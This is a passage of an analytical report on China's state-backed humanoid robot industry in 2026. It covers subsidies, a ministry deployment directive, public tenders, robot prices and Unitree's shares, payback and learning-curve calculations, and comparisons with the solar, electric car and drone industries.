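| Form of support | Size | What it pays for |
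|---|---|---|
| 15th Five-Year Plan, 2026–2030 | No budget of its own | Marks embodied AI as a priority that ministries and provinces can fund |
| National venture guidance fund and three regional funds | 1 trillion yuan over 20 years | Stakes in companies across many new technologies |
| District grants, such as those in Minhang, Shanghai | Up to 30 million yuan for developing a part, and up to 5 million a year for computing | 30% of the company's costs |
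| Help with sales and running costs, such as in Beijing's E-Town zone | Not given | Sales subsidies, free workspace, computing, data vouchers |
| Training centres | $18 million to equip one centre in Liuzhou | Humanoids and related hardware |
| Purchases by state companies | $1 billion planned by State Grid | Humanoids, two-armed robots and robot dogs |

MERICS reports that the funds will invest the trillion yuan in robotics companies "and other emerging technologies". Spread evenly over 20 years, that is 50 billion yuan a year for all the favoured industries, and nobody knows how much humanoid makers will get.

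In February 2026 Shanghai's Minhang district offered to pay 30% of what a company spends on developing motors, sensors, joints or robot chips, provided that the company owns the design and has begun to sell the product. The district also rewards companies that buy an embodied AI product, develop it further and put it to use. The buyer and seller must be unaffiliated, which stops a corporate group from collecting the money by trading with itself.

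Minhang wrote these rules to carry out a citywide plan. *Shanghai maps out plan for embodied AI* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) sets goals for 2027 of 100 leading firms, 100 uses, 100 competitive products and more than 50 billion yuan of output. *北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）* (Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission) sets targets for the same year of at least 50 core firms, 50 mass-produced products, 100 large-scale uses and more than 10,000 robots. Shenzhen is aiming for a $15 billion cluster of more than 1,200 companies by 2027, according to the Reuters investigation carried by SigmaLive. The Shanghai and Shenzhen targets total about 150 billion yuan, roughly 50 times China Electronics News's estimate of world spending on humanoids in 2025. This comparison exaggerates the mismatch because the targets cover all embodied AI, not just humanoids. Still, the plans are so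 similar that the planning agency's warning against blindly following trends seems to apply to these cities.

Robotics may receive more state money. *China's humanoid boom hits its next bottleneck* (Yu, 2026) describes a state-backed commitment to shift a sizeable part of China's technology incentives from electric cars to robotics. Such a shift would fit with Beijing's decision to halve the tax exemption for electric cars in 2026.

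### The June 2026 directive

The industry ministry's June 2026 campaign, which Cheung sees as China's way of supplying customers for its robots, was a directive to provinces and central state companies. According to China Policy's *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment*, ten provinces and cities, including Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Sichuan, must each pick at least 20 workplaces where robots can train on real tasks. Each participating central state company must pick at least ten.

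At each site the employer forms a consortium with a robot maker, software developers and researchers. The employer gives its partners access to the workplace and data about the work, and the consortium agrees in advance on goals and on who owns the results. The employer or an outside body then measures success rates, safety and cost. If a project passes, provinces and state companies are supposed to repeat it at similar sites. Work plans were due on 30 June and final reports on 30 November.

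Press reports differ on the main target. Caixin's *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026* (2026) reports a target of more than 10,000 humanoids in commercial use, while Trivium China's *Beijing turns SOEs into humanoid robot test beds* (2026) reports a target of 10,000 robots deployed. Tian's *From dance to factory floor* (2026) says Beijing wants to "support the deployment of 10,000 units".

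The ministry's own wording, quoted by Xinhua, is weaker than any of these. By the end of 2026, the campaign should produce more than 100 valuable uses and help to form the capability to deploy robots on a scale of ten thousand (万台级规模落地能力). Officials could claim success with far fewer than 10,000 robots at work if they could argue that the country was ready to deploy that many.

The target also covers robots other than humanoids. Provinces and companies fill in an official planning template with the number of "humanoid robots, quadruped robots and other" machines, on legs or wheels, so a robot dog on patrol counts. The template's sample entry lists ten robots at one site. If that is typical, the 200 sites required of the ten provinces would use 2,000 robots, and to reach 10,000, 80 central state companies with ten sites each would have to use the other 8,000. The sample may not reflect the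 real plans, but it suggests that the provinces' minimum quotas would fall well short of the target.

The directive is also an attempt to stop local governments from wasting money on redundant projects. The ministry argues in an explanation published by China Electronics News that shared training sites avoid duplicate construction. Gasgoo's *Two government agencies move to accelerate humanoid robot development* describes the earlier training grounds as repetitive and predicts that the campaign will restrain herd behaviour. Under the template, near-identical sites count as one. But the ministry leaves most of the cost to provinces and state companies, which are to use special funds and rewards, and it promises to favour the strongest performers in future projects. This gives provinces a reason to outspend one another, which is how the duplication began.

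The directive also encourages leasing and payment by use, so that employers can try a robot without buying one. It supports local trials of robot insurance as well. State companies had already formed a group with private firms, universities and research institutes in February, according to Xinhua's *China's central SOEs launch embodied intelligence consortium* (2026).

### What public bodies have bought

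Reuters reviewed nearly 1,000 completed public tenders and found that Chinese governments at all levels spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million in the first half of 2025 and $6 million in the first half of 2024. The totals include training systems, other equipment and demonstration projects as well as robots.

According to IDC, Chinese customers accounted for 78% of shipments in the same six months. If they paid the world average price, they spent around $580 million, and the tenders would equal roughly 40% of that. The true share could be lower, because the tenders covered more than robots, or higher, because Reuters gives its total as a minimum and Chinese buyers probably paid less than the world average.

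The tenders alone do not establish Reuters's conclusion that government purchases and subsidies, rather than market forces, have created the demand for humanoids so far. On the estimate above, more than half of the spending in China came from other buyers, such as private laboratories, rental firms and technology companies. The conclusion holds only if many of those buyers also depend on discounts or grants, and the tender records cannot show whether they do.

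The dependence is clearer at individual companies. UBTech, a Shenzhen maker of full-size humanoids, won contracts worth at least $123 million from state-owned enterprises in the last three months of 2025. Its humanoid revenue for the whole year was $122 million. UBTech therefore entered 2026 with large orders from state customers, although the state did not necessarily buy everything the company sold in 2025. UBTech shipped 1,079 full-size humanoids that year, or about $113,000 in revenue per robot, nearly four times IDC's average. The higher figure probably reflects the size of the robots and the systems sold with them.

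Deep Robotics, from Hangzhou, disclosed that subsidies made up about 42% of its $4.2 million net profit in 2025, so it would have made roughly $2.4 million without them. The company is weak evidence about humanoids because it sold only four of them in two years, and its business is mainly quadrupeds and wheeled robots.

#### Training centres

UBTech also supplied the centre in Liuzhou, in southern China, under an $18 million contract from the Guangxi regional government. The centre holds more than 100 humanoids. Each trainer wears a headset that shows what a robot sees, and the robot copies the trainer's arm movements to sort crates, pack noodles or make coffee. The centre aims to sell the recordings to factories as training data. Three staff members told Reuters that the centre depends on subsidies and has no clear path to profit, because it costs a lot to run and the data sells for little.

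Beijing's Shijingshan district has paid for similar centres. In April 2025 it opened a 3,000-square-metre centre where more than 100 humanoids practise assembling parts, cleaning bathrooms and picking tomatoes. The district supplied the building and funding, and a private robotics company supplied the machines and staff, according to Shijingshan District Government's *3,000㎡! Beijing's First Humanoid Robot Data Training Center Inaugurated in Shijingshan* (2025). Shijingshan District Government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025) describes a second centre that followed six months later, with 10,000 square metres of space and 16 full-size copies of workplaces and homes.

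The government puts money into the industry twice through these centres, first by buying the robots and then by covering the losses of the business that uses them.

#### State Grid's plan

The largest purchase announced so far is from State Grid, the state-owned power utility. In April 2026 it said it would spend $1 billion on humanoids, two-armed robots and robot dogs to maintain the grid and inspect substations. That is more than four times the total value of the tenders Reuters found for the first half of the year, though State Grid's money covers three kinds of robot and may take years to spend.

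State media reported that each machine would save $74,000 to $119,000 a year in labour costs. Guotai Securities assumes a factory worker costs 80,000 yuan a year (about $12,000), so one robot would have to replace six to ten such workers to save that much. The claim looks optimistic for a humanoid, although grid workers who do dangerous jobs may cost much more than factory workers, and a robot dog can patrol a substation all night.

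Hu (2026), in *宇树科技盘中市值重回3000亿元*, reports that a unit of China National Petroleum, another state energy company, plans a joint venture with Unitree to sell industrial robots.

### Factory plans and paid work

In May 2026 the parts maker Lingyi iTech started production at a "super factory" in Beijing's E-Town. The company's vice president credited the city's support for getting the plant from planning to production in four months. The first phase is meant to produce 10,000 robots a year, and the company wants to reach 500,000 by 2030. Bank of America expects worldwide shipments of 1.2 million humanoids that year, so the plant could supply about 40% of them if it made only humanoids.

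Other makers are expanding too. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that AgiBot reached 15,000 humanoids in June, almost certainly a running total. The research firm GGII thinks China's output could reach 200,000 in 2026, twice the ministry's forecast, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026). Even if the June directive put 10,000 humanoids and no robot dogs to work, they would make up only a tenth of the 100,000 the ministry forecasts.

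Paid work exists, but on a much smaller scale:

- Galbot runs robots in pharmacies in more than two dozen Chinese cities. The robot has a head and arms on a wheeled base, takes about a minute to fetch a product and succeeds more than 95% of the time, according to the company.
- RobotEra has put robots into more than ten logistics centres with China Post and the courier SF Express. Caixin reports that some reach 85% of a human worker's efficiency.
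- Spirit AI's robot has tested battery packs at a plant of the battery maker CATL, and AgiBot's have done assembly work at a tablet factory.

The 85% is far better than results elsewhere. UBTech's founder has said that humanoids in Chinese factories work at half of human efficiency. A staff member at Liuzhou told Reuters that the robots there did simple tasks at 20% of a person's speed or output, but thought they might catch up in two or three years. The difference in results probably has a lot to do with the work, because parcels are fairly uniform and dropping one seldom stops a production line.

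Factory work has stricter requirements. The sample entry in the ministry's template describes a robot that plugs high-voltage test connectors into battery packs. It must place each plug to within half a millimetre, finish in 15 seconds and succeed at least 99% of the time. At that pace a robot makes 1,920 connections in an eight-hour shift, so a 99% success rate leaves about 19 failures. At 95%, the rate that Galbot reports for its much slower pharmacy work, there would be 96 failures.

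Robots are getting better at working in unfamiliar places, which has been one of their main weaknesses. Hu reports that researchers at Apple put their own control system on a Unitree G1 and ran 360 single-task tests in six real settings that nobody had mapped beforehand. Running this American software, the robot succeeded 91% of the time, which is impressive in unfamiliar settings but still means about one failure in eleven.

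Pan Helin, an economist who advises the industry ministry, thinks the real boom in humanoid robots could come next year or in a decade. In Global Times' *Unitree Robotics shares plunge 18% on 2nd trading day* (2026), he blames high costs and competition from existing machines, since humanoids struggle to beat industrial robots in factories or robot vacuums in homes. At Xiaomi's car plant in Beijing, ordinary automation already does 91% of the assembly.

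It is harder to say whether the industry already has overcapacity. Solar analysts can point to polysilicon plants running at 35% of capacity, but there seem to be no comparable figures for humanoid factories. So far the evidence is that planned capacity far exceeds proven commercial demand.

### Prices, rents and Unitree's shares

| Robot | Price in yuan | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree, average humanoid | 593,000 | 2023 |
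| Unitree, average humanoid | 260,000 | 2024 |
| Unitree, average humanoid | 167,000 | First nine months of 2025 |
| Leju Kuavo, average | 308,100 | 2025 |
| Unitree G1+ | 95,000 | September 2026 |
| Astribot T1, an industrial model | from 89,900 | 2026 |
| Booster K1 | from 29,900 | 2026 |
| Unitree R1 | from 26,900 | 2026 |
| Noetix Bumi, a consumer model | 9,998 | 2026 |

Unitree's average price fell by 72% in two years, but the company was also selling more small robots. The average price of Leju's Kuavo, a single series of full-size humanoids, fell by 26% in 2025, which is a better guide to how fast prices are falling for comparable machines. Morgan Stanley expects the average price of a humanoid to fall by 15% in 2026 and then rise slightly.

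Some of the decline reflects lower costs. Unitree makes more than 90% of its core components itself, according to its filings, and higher output spreads the cost of research and machinery over more robots. Caixin reports signs of involution in the easier parts of the market, such as entertainment and upper-body robots, where the worry is that the leaders will cut prices to drive out weaker firms and then raise them.

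Rents have dropped faster than prices. A manager at the rental platform Sharebot told Reuters that a dancing robot now rents for $440 to $600 a day, down from about $1,500 in 2025. At the new rates, a company that bought a G1+ would recover the price in 24 to 33 days of bookings, before transport and staff costs. That is still a quick return, but it depends on demand for dancing robots at events, and a fall in rents of at least 60% in a year suggests that supply has grown faster than demand.

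Unitree is profitable. Its revenue rose 56% to 1.8 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026). Excluding one-off items, its profit fell 19% from a year earlier to 349 million yuan, mainly because it spent much more on AI models. That profit was still 19% of revenue, so Unitree is not selling below cost, and the largest makers may be in better financial health than solar firms were at the bottom of their slump. Unitree also sells many robot dogs, so its accounts do not show what it earns on humanoids alone.

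Investors have struggled to value Unitree. The company lost more than 200 billion yuan in market value in its first trading week (Ma, 2026, *Unitree sheds over 200b yuan in first trading week*), and the loss exceeded 230 billion yuan a month after listing (Dong and Ren, 2026, *鲸算π丨宇树科技上市满月，市值蒸发超2300亿元*). Eastmoney's *宇树科技差0.03元翻绿！股价午后快速回落* (2026) gives the share price at the end of November.

| Date in 2026 | Unitree share price, yuan |
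|---|---|
| Issue price | 150.80 |
| 19 August, first trade | 1,100 |
| 19 August, close | 845 |
| 26 August, close | 591.53 |
| 18 September, close | 514.98 |
| 15 October, lowest point | 404.03 |
| 30 November, during trading | 818.25 |

The early fall is limited evidence about robots in particular, because all 15 companies that listed in China that August were below their first-day price after 20 trading days, most of them by 20% to 40%. Unitree was down 44%, the second-largest drop. The company's results do not easily explain the recovery, since the share price doubled in about six weeks, during which Unitree reported a fall in quarterly profit. On 26 October the shares traded at 465 times the past year's earnings, compared with about 38 times for makers of general equipment. Unitree warned that its valuation could fall if commercial use grew more slowly than expected.

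Unitree's listing does change who is paying. The company set aside 2 billion yuan, nearly half the proceeds, to develop AI models for robots. A grant on the Minhang scale would be small by comparison. If other makers can list on similar terms, ordinary shareholders will take on much of the risk that local governments carry now. If Unitree's shares collapse, those makers will need public money for longer.

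### When a robot pays for itself

A factory manager can work out how long a robot takes to pay for itself by dividing its price by what it saves each year:

payback in years = price ÷ (yearly labour cost × shifts × output relative to a worker − yearly running cost)

The yearly labour cost here is for one worker on one shift. At MERICS' average prices of 300,000 to 500,000 yuan and a labour cost of 80,000 yuan, a robot that fully replaces one worker takes 3.75 to 6.25 years to pay for itself, and one with half of a human's output takes twice as long. The table adds other cases, some with yearly running costs of 10% of the price. The 10% is an assumption, since few humanoids have worked long enough to show what repairs, electricity and software cost.

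| Shifts a day | Output relative to a worker | Running cost | Payback at 300,000 yuan | Payback at 500,000 yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | none | 3.75 years | 6.25 years |
| 1 | 50% | none | 7.5 years | 12.5 years |
| 1 | 20% | none | 18.75 years | 31.25 years |
| 2 | 50% | none | 3.75 years | 6.25 years |
| 2 | 50% | 10% a year | 6 years | 16.7 years |
| 3 | 50% | 10% a year | 3.3 years | 7.1 years |
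| 2 | 85% | 10% a year | 2.8 years | 5.8 years |

None of these cases meets the two-year target that Guotai Securities assumes. Extra shifts help a great deal, so the best early customers are places that work day and night. But a seemingly modest running cost can cancel much of the gain, especially for the more expensive robot. Supervision could cancel all of it, because a factory saves no labour if one worker has to watch two robots that each do half a worker's job.

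The robot must also last long enough to recover its price. Ignoring interest, the most a factory should pay is the labour cost the robot saves over its life, minus its running costs. For a robot that works two shifts at half of human output, with annual running costs of 10% of its price, that is about 185,000 yuan if it lasts three years, 267,000 if it lasts five and 356,000 if it lasts eight. Only the eight-year figure falls within the current price range.

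Some robots already cost less than Guotai's threshold of 160,000 yuan, including Astribot's T1 at 89,900 yuan, but the threshold assumes that a robot does everything the worker did. At the 20% of human output that Reuters heard about in Liuzhou, a T1 working one shift would take 5.6 years to recover its purchase price, excluding running costs. For the cheaper models, better performance now matters more than another price cut.

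Subsidies shorten the payback for the buyer without making the robot more useful. A 400,000-yuan humanoid that worked two shifts at half a worker's output and saved 80,000 yuan a year would pay for itself in five years. If the city covered 30% of the price, the payback would fall to 3.5 years, but taxpayers would have paid the other 120,000 yuan. High wages also shorten the payback, without public money. Where a worker costs 240,000 yuan a year, a 300,000-yuan robot working one shift at half a worker's output would pay for itself in 2.5 years. Chinese humanoids could therefore make commercial sense in rich countries before they do in China, if those countries allow their import.

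### Whether surplus robots produce useful data

Robert Wu claims that overproduction is worthwhile because it generates training data. This can be tested against the estimates that Poe Zhao cites, which imply a shortage of 99.5 million hours of data. Far fewer than the 100,000 robots that Beijing expects factories to make in 2026 could help fill that gap, because a robot that dances at a shopping centre collects little data on handling objects. If 10,000 robots, the number in the June directive, each recorded for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, the time needed would depend on how much of the recording was usable. Liuzhou's success rates give a range for the usable share.

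| Usable share of the recordings | 10,000 robots | 100,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5 years | 6 months |
| 1 in 50, as with an experienced trainer at Liuzhou | 250 years | 25 years |
| 1 in 300, as with a novice | 1,500 years | 150 years |

This assumes that good and bad attempts take equally long, and the figure of 100 million hours may be badly wrong. Even so, improving the trainers and the equipment would do more than building robots. In the table, ten times as many robots make the work ten times faster, but making every attempt usable, rather than one in 50, makes it 50 times faster.

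For 100,000 robots, paying one trainer per robot a factory worker's wage would also cost 8 billion yuan a year, and at the experienced trainer's rate the work would take 25 years. When Reuters visited Liuzhou in April, about a dozen trainers were guiding some of the more than 100 robots while the others stood in rows, so more robots would not have produced more data that day.

The low price of the data is another reason for doubt. If developers badly needed recordings like Liuzhou's, they would pay well for them, and the centre would not be struggling to cover its costs. Developers may be short of cash, but it seems at least as likely that the recordings are of little use to them because one maker's robots differ so much from another's.

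Developers also have other sources of training data. MERICS describes attempts to teach robots from videos of people. Galbot trains its robot hands largely on simulated grasps, and Unitree teaches its robots complex movements in simulation. If these methods work, they will reduce the data shortage and weaken the case for building surplus robots, since simulation needs hardly any. The start-up X Square Robot has trained its models on data from 100 real homes, which gave it varied lighting, clutter and unfamiliar objects without a large fleet.

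Wu's argument is strongest for robots that record data while doing a real job, because nobody has to guide them and their work covers part of the cost. The June directive is meant to achieve this. If every hour were usable, ten thousand such robots could close the gap in about five years. But they would first have to be good enough for an employer to leave them on the job, and most robots now being made are not.

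## Whether humanoid robots will follow the earlier industries

Solar panels, electric cars and small drones already did their basic job when Chinese factories began making them by the million. Most humanoid robots do not do theirs, and they differ from the earlier products in other ways that affect whether subsidised mass production succeeds.

### Six features compared

| Feature | Solar panels | Electric cars | Small drones | Humanoids, late 2026 |
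|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled design | Yes, though cell types change | Yes | Yes, from about 2013 | No, makers still differ on legs, wheels, hands and joints |
| Proven demand | Yes, after European laws guaranteed a price for the power | Yes, people already bought cars | Yes, from hobbyists, then farmers and police | Mostly shows, research and state buyers |
| Where the value lies | Hardware | Mostly hardware | Hardware and flight software | Cost in hardware, usefulness in software |
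| Changing supplier | Easy | Fairly easy | Hard for large fleets | Easy until a robot has learned a site's tasks |
| Parts shared with other industries | Few | Batteries, and much of the body | Many, from consumer electronics | Many, from electric cars |
| Foreign markets | Open until about 2012 | Mostly open until 2024 | Mostly open until late 2025 | United States closed to new models, Europe open |

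The case for subsidising large-scale production is weaker while the design of humanoid robots is unsettled, because experience with one design may be worth little once another replaces it. McKinsey's article *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* calls the industry "premodular". No company sells a standard robot joint the way some sell car engines, so most robot makers design their own. McKinsey names three conditions for moving to mass production, none of which is fully in place: orders that suppliers can predict for several years, stable designs for the main subsystems, and common standards for connecting them.

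Demand is also weaker than the shipment totals suggest. Le Fil Robotique's *À quelle distance sont les humanoïdes chinois d'un véritable « moment ChatGPT » ?* (2026) summarises an article from the think tank Chatham House, which found that entertainment and demonstrations made up 33.6% of humanoid uses in the first half of 2026, research and data collection 27%, and manufacturing and logistics less than 20%. Paul Triolo writes in Tech Buzz China that some makers were selling humanoids to factories owned by their own investors. Such sales are poor evidence that an ordinary factory would buy one.

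The hardware is well ahead of the software. Gasgoo's *Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling to Enter Factories?* (2026) reports that humanoids beat the human records for the 100, 400 and 1,500 metres and the high jump at a robot sports competition in August 2026. Running requires a robot to control its own body on a predictable surface, while factory work also requires it to handle objects whose positions vary slightly each time.

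Software also affects which companies keep their customers. A solar developer can change supplier with every order, which is one reason panel makers compete so hard on price. A factory that has spent months training a robot would have to repeat much of that work on another company's machine, so the leading robot makers might keep their customers, as DJI has. But customers could instead stay with a software company, since Apple's researchers got a Unitree robot to work well with their own control system.

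Foreign buyers paid for much of the early growth of China's solar industry, but Chinese robot makers export only a small share of their humanoids and can no longer sell new models in the United States. They must rely more on buyers in China, where lower wages mean that each robot saves its buyer less.

### What carries over from electric cars

Humanoids start with a better supply of parts than electric cars had. 李 (2026), in *“代号‘尧舜禹’”“年内自用2万台”等消息不实！*, quotes an estimate that the supply chains for smart cars and robots overlap by 60 to 70%. The overlap is probably smaller by cost, because the robot's most expensive parts are only partly shared. The cost shares below are McKinsey's.

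| Part of the robot | Share of parts cost | Available from the car industry | Still scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% | Motors, bearings, power electronics | Precision gearboxes and roller screws |
| Sensors | 10–20% | Cameras, radar, lidar | Force and touch sensors |
| Computing and control | 10–15% | Driving chips, microcontrollers | A safety-certified controller for the whole robot |
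| Batteries | 5–10% | Cells | Little |

Shared parts still need adapting. McKinsey notes that vision hardware from self-driving programmes is often too bulky or uses too much power for a humanoid. XPeng has gone furthest in reusing its own technology. Its IRON robot carries three of the company's Turing chips and shares a vision system with its cars, according to Gasgoo's *Are Automakers' "Competitors" About to Change?* (2026).

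Robot makers can reuse car factories less directly than car parts. Tesla converted its Model S and Model X line in California to make its Optimus robot, but XPeng built its robot line from scratch and mainly borrowed the car industry's quality-control methods. The robot maker Leju worked with the machinery company Dongfang Precision on an automated line for 10,000 humanoids, run to car-industry delivery standards.

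### What BYD, XPeng and Xiaomi are doing

Nearly 20 Chinese carmakers had entered robotics by September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese NEV makers charge into robotics as new growth frontier* (2026). Cui Dongshu, who heads the China Passenger Car Association, says the carmakers want a second source of growth. He thinks they may have an edge over start-ups because they can test robots in their own plants.

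BYD set up an embodied AI research team in 2022 and has since built several kinds of industrial robot. According to Gasgoo's *BYD's Humanoid Robot to Debut in August* (2026), executive vice-president Stella Li wants two or three humanoids in every showroom to greet customers and demonstrate cars, and expects them to be ready within one to two years. The company also owns about 2.3% of AgiBot and 8% of PaXini, which makes touch sensors, robot hands and humanoids. City News Service's *China Automakers Parlay Smart Car Technologies to Humanoid Robots* reported that BYD was targeting 20,000 humanoids in its own operations in 2026, but BYD has denied any such plan. Li said its focus for now was industrial robots, according to the China Securities Journal's *比亚迪辟谣，事关人形机器人* (2026).

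XPeng has bet the most on humanoids. Its robotics unit raised more than $900 million at a valuation above $6.3 billion, and in September it opened a production line on which machines do over 80% of the core work, according to Xinhua (*XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end*, 2026). In October XPeng planned mass production by the end of 2026 and a European launch in 2027 (TechNode, *XPENG plans humanoid robot deliveries in 2027 and European rollout*, 2026). By late November it had delayed production to January and planned an external launch in the second quarter (TechNode, *XPeng plans January production of IRON humanoid robot*, 2026). The first robots will greet customers and guide visitors at XPeng's own stores and sites.

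*Race against Tesla* (Ren, 2026) reports that He Xiaopeng, XPeng's chief executive, expects to sell a million robots by 2030. XPeng had aimed for a capacity of just over 1,000 a month by the end of 2026. At that rate, making a million robots would take about 83 years.

Xiaomi has tested humanoid robots on assembly work at its car plant. After three months of improvement, they loaded self-tapping nuts with a 98% success rate, one percentage point below that of human workers, according to Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026). They had a 90% success rate at sorting console covers and folding bins.

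Other carmakers are moving more slowly. GAC is aiming for mass production in 2027 and Changan for 2028, according to Gasgoo's *Beyond the Wheel, the Iron Men Set Out*, while NIO has said it will invest in robot companies rather than build robots itself.

The factory trials have mostly disappointed. *China's Automakers Scale Back Humanoid Robot Ambitions as Reality Bites* (An, Zhai and Ding, 2026) reports that BMW, Geely, Xiaomi, Changan and GAC all took humanoids off their production lines because of high costs, low efficiency, poor accuracy and rapid wear. Carmakers are now trying the robots on simpler jobs such as sorting parts. Two weeks later, Gasgoo reported that Xiaomi was still running practical tests of its robots in its car factories. Both accounts could be right if Xiaomi moved the robots from the working line to a trial area.

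Carmakers had a sensible reason to try humanoids, because final assembly still depends on people and a factory that uses conventional robot arms must pay to rearrange its line whenever a model changes. But Zhou Jun, who runs smart manufacturing at Geely, told An and colleagues that an arm able to lift 270 kg costs a fraction of the price of a humanoid. Such an arm runs for an average of 80,000 to 100,000 hours between failures, or at least nine years of continuous operation.

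### How cheap humanoids could become

Learning-curve projections vary widely with the learning rate. The table shows how many robots the world would have to build before the cost fell to 160,000 yuan, the price at which Guotai Securities thinks Chinese factories would buy. It starts from a 400,000-yuan industrial humanoid and about 20,000 robots built worldwide by the end of 2025.

| Learning rate | Cost after six doublings | Robots built before cost reaches 160,000 yuan |
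|---|---|---|
| 10% | 213,000 yuan | 8.3 million |
| 15% | 151,000 yuan | 1 million |
| 20% | 105,000 yuan | 340,000 |
| 28%, as solar panel prices suggest | 56,000 yuan | 140,000 |

Six doublings would take the total to about 1.3 million robots. If sales grew steadily from about 60,000 in 2026 to the 1.2 million that Bank of America expects in 2030, the total would pass that level early in 2030. If the cost fell 20% with each doubling, it would reach 160,000 yuan in 2028, but if it fell 10%, it would not do so until well into the 2030s.

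There seems to be no measured learning rate for robot parts or for industrial robots. The indirect evidence is closer to 10% than to 20%:

- The best measurement for a related product is Barwick and colleagues' 9.2% for car batteries.
- The average price of Leju's Kuavo fell 26% in 2025. Interact Analysis's figures imply that cumulative world output doubled a little more than three times that year, so the price fell by 8 or 9% per doubling.
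- GGII expects prices to fall in 2027 by 4% for mid-sized humanoids, 10% for small ones and 13% for large ones, according to Yicai Global. If cumulative output doubles once that year, those are also the falls per doubling.

Two of these three are prices, which a price war may have pushed down, so the true rate could be even lower. A 10% rate is a fair guide to how much extra production would cut costs, although other advances may bring total costs down somewhat faster.

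Sharing parts with cars makes humanoids cheaper to begin with, but it probably also slows later cost declines. Factories already make so many car motors and battery cells that a million humanoids would add little to the cumulative output of those parts. If such parts account for half the cost of a 400,000-yuan robot and their cost stays the same, six doublings of robot output would lower the total only to about 252,000 yuan if the other half gets 20% cheaper with each doubling, or 306,000 yuan if it gets 10% cheaper.

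Joint drives are a similar case. If each of the world's five million industrial robots has six joints, they contain about 30 million drives. Tesla's Optimus has 28 in its body, not counting the hands, so it would take roughly a million such humanoids to double that number. McKinsey is more optimistic and expects parts with strong links to cars to get cheaper faster. That is plausible at first, when a maker can replace a custom part with a mass-produced one.

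### Why a cheap robot can still be a bad buy

Xiaomi's nut station shows how little the purchase price matters when a robot makes mistakes. City News Service reports that the robots originally took 76 seconds per nut and succeeded about 90% of the time. At that rate, a robot would attempt about 380 nuts in eight hours and fail on about 38. If a worker needs five minutes to fix each one, repairs take more than three hours of that worker's day, even if the robot was free. At a 98% success rate, with the same pace and repair time, the lost time falls to about 40 minutes.

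The improvement took one quarter and came from refining the robots' work at that station, not from making more robots. If other stations improved as quickly, humanoids could become worth buying well before the learning curve lowered their price. But the 98% figure is for one task in one plant and may not carry over to other tasks or plants.

### What forecasters expect

The industry would have to grow much faster than it did in 2026 to meet forecasts for 2030. The largest forecast for carmaking comes from Wan Xin, who works for UQI, a logistics firm that UBTech co-founded and that sells robots to car plants.

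| Forecaster | Forecast | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| GGII, in Yicai Global | Almost 60,000 humanoids shipped in 2026, more than 50,000 of them in China's count, and a first shakeout in 2027 | Funding stays tight and factory orders stay scattered |
| Morgan Stanley | Average price falls 15% in 2026, then rises slightly | Buyers move to larger models, if GGII is right that every size gets cheaper |
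| Bank of America | 1.2 million shipped in 2030 | Sales roughly double every year from GGII's 2026 figure |
| Wan, in Gasgoo | Chinese carmaking needs 750,000 humanoids within three to five years | Robots replace 15% of five million workers, one for one |

GGII's estimate for China is below the 60,000 the industry expected at the start of the year and about half of the ministry's output forecast. Unsold stock could explain some of the gap with the ministry's figure, because the ministry counts production and GGII counts shipments. Gasgoo's *The "Schism" in Humanoid Robotics* quotes the firm's research chief, Wang Xianbin, who expects no clear progress on large-scale pilot use before the second half of 2027.

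GGII predicts a mild shakeout, with more than 15% of humanoid companies closing or being sold within three years. If the share is close to 15%, about two dozen of China's roughly 150 makers would close or be sold, leaving more than 120 competing in 2029.

### Three possible paths

A few surviving Chinese makers could dominate the world market, as in electric cars. That would require private employers to start reordering robots at full price, designs to settle enough for makers to build up production experience, and Europe or other rich markets to stay open. Signs of this path would be repeat orders from companies that hold no shares in the maker and a rising share of exports. Unitree's profits fit this path, and XPeng's European launch will be an early test, but repeat orders are still hard to find in the public record.

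The industry could instead spend years making robots that few people use, if the software stays unreliable while cities and investors keep weak firms alive. EngineAI, a Shenzhen maker that Triolo visited, aimed to build about 5,000 robots a year on lines that could each make more than 10,000, although it was holding output down partly to stabilise quality. Investors put 81.8 billion yuan into Chinese humanoid makers in the first nine months of 2026, about eight times the revenue GGII expects from the country's humanoid sales in the whole year. Funding on this scale can support a glut for a long time. GGII says funding cooled in the fourth quarter, and if that continues the weaker firms will fail sooner.

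On the third path, wheeled or fixed robots built for particular jobs take most of the work, and parts makers do well whichever type of robot wins. This requires only that employers care more about the job than the robot's shape, and the carmakers' retreat suggests they do. Galbot, whose pharmacy robots run on wheels, says its S1 model has replaced workers who moved and picked materials at a CATL battery plant. AgiBot says a robot it developed with the carmaker SAIC-GM handles a battery cell in about two seconds on a working production line.

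Parts makers depend little on humanoids. RoboSense, which also makes lidar for cars, sold 282,600 units for robots in the first half of 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Even if every humanoid shipped in those months had carried one, humanoids would have accounted for less than a tenth of those sales.

The evidence from late 2026 fits the third path best. It is also compatible with a glut, because suppliers could still sell motors and sensors to makers of other machines even if there were too many complete humanoids. Chinese humanoids could still dominate the world market, but only if their software improves, which extra factories cannot guarantee.

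## Actuators and rare-earth magnets

Parts makers can do well whichever type of robot succeeds. No country leads in every part of a robot joint. Japanese and German companies still make the best precision gears and screws, while China makes nearly all the magnets inside the motors.

### How a robot joint works

A rotary actuator sits at the joint and turns it directly, as at a shoulder. A linear actuator is a rod that lengthens or shortens to bend a knee or elbow, much as a muscle does, by pulling on the limb a few centimetres from the hinge.

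Both start with an electric motor. Current in the motor's copper coils pushes against the field of its permanent magnets and makes the shaft spin. Stronger magnets let the motor produce the same torque, or turning force, with less current. The heat in the coils rises with the square of the current, so doubling the current quadruples the heat.

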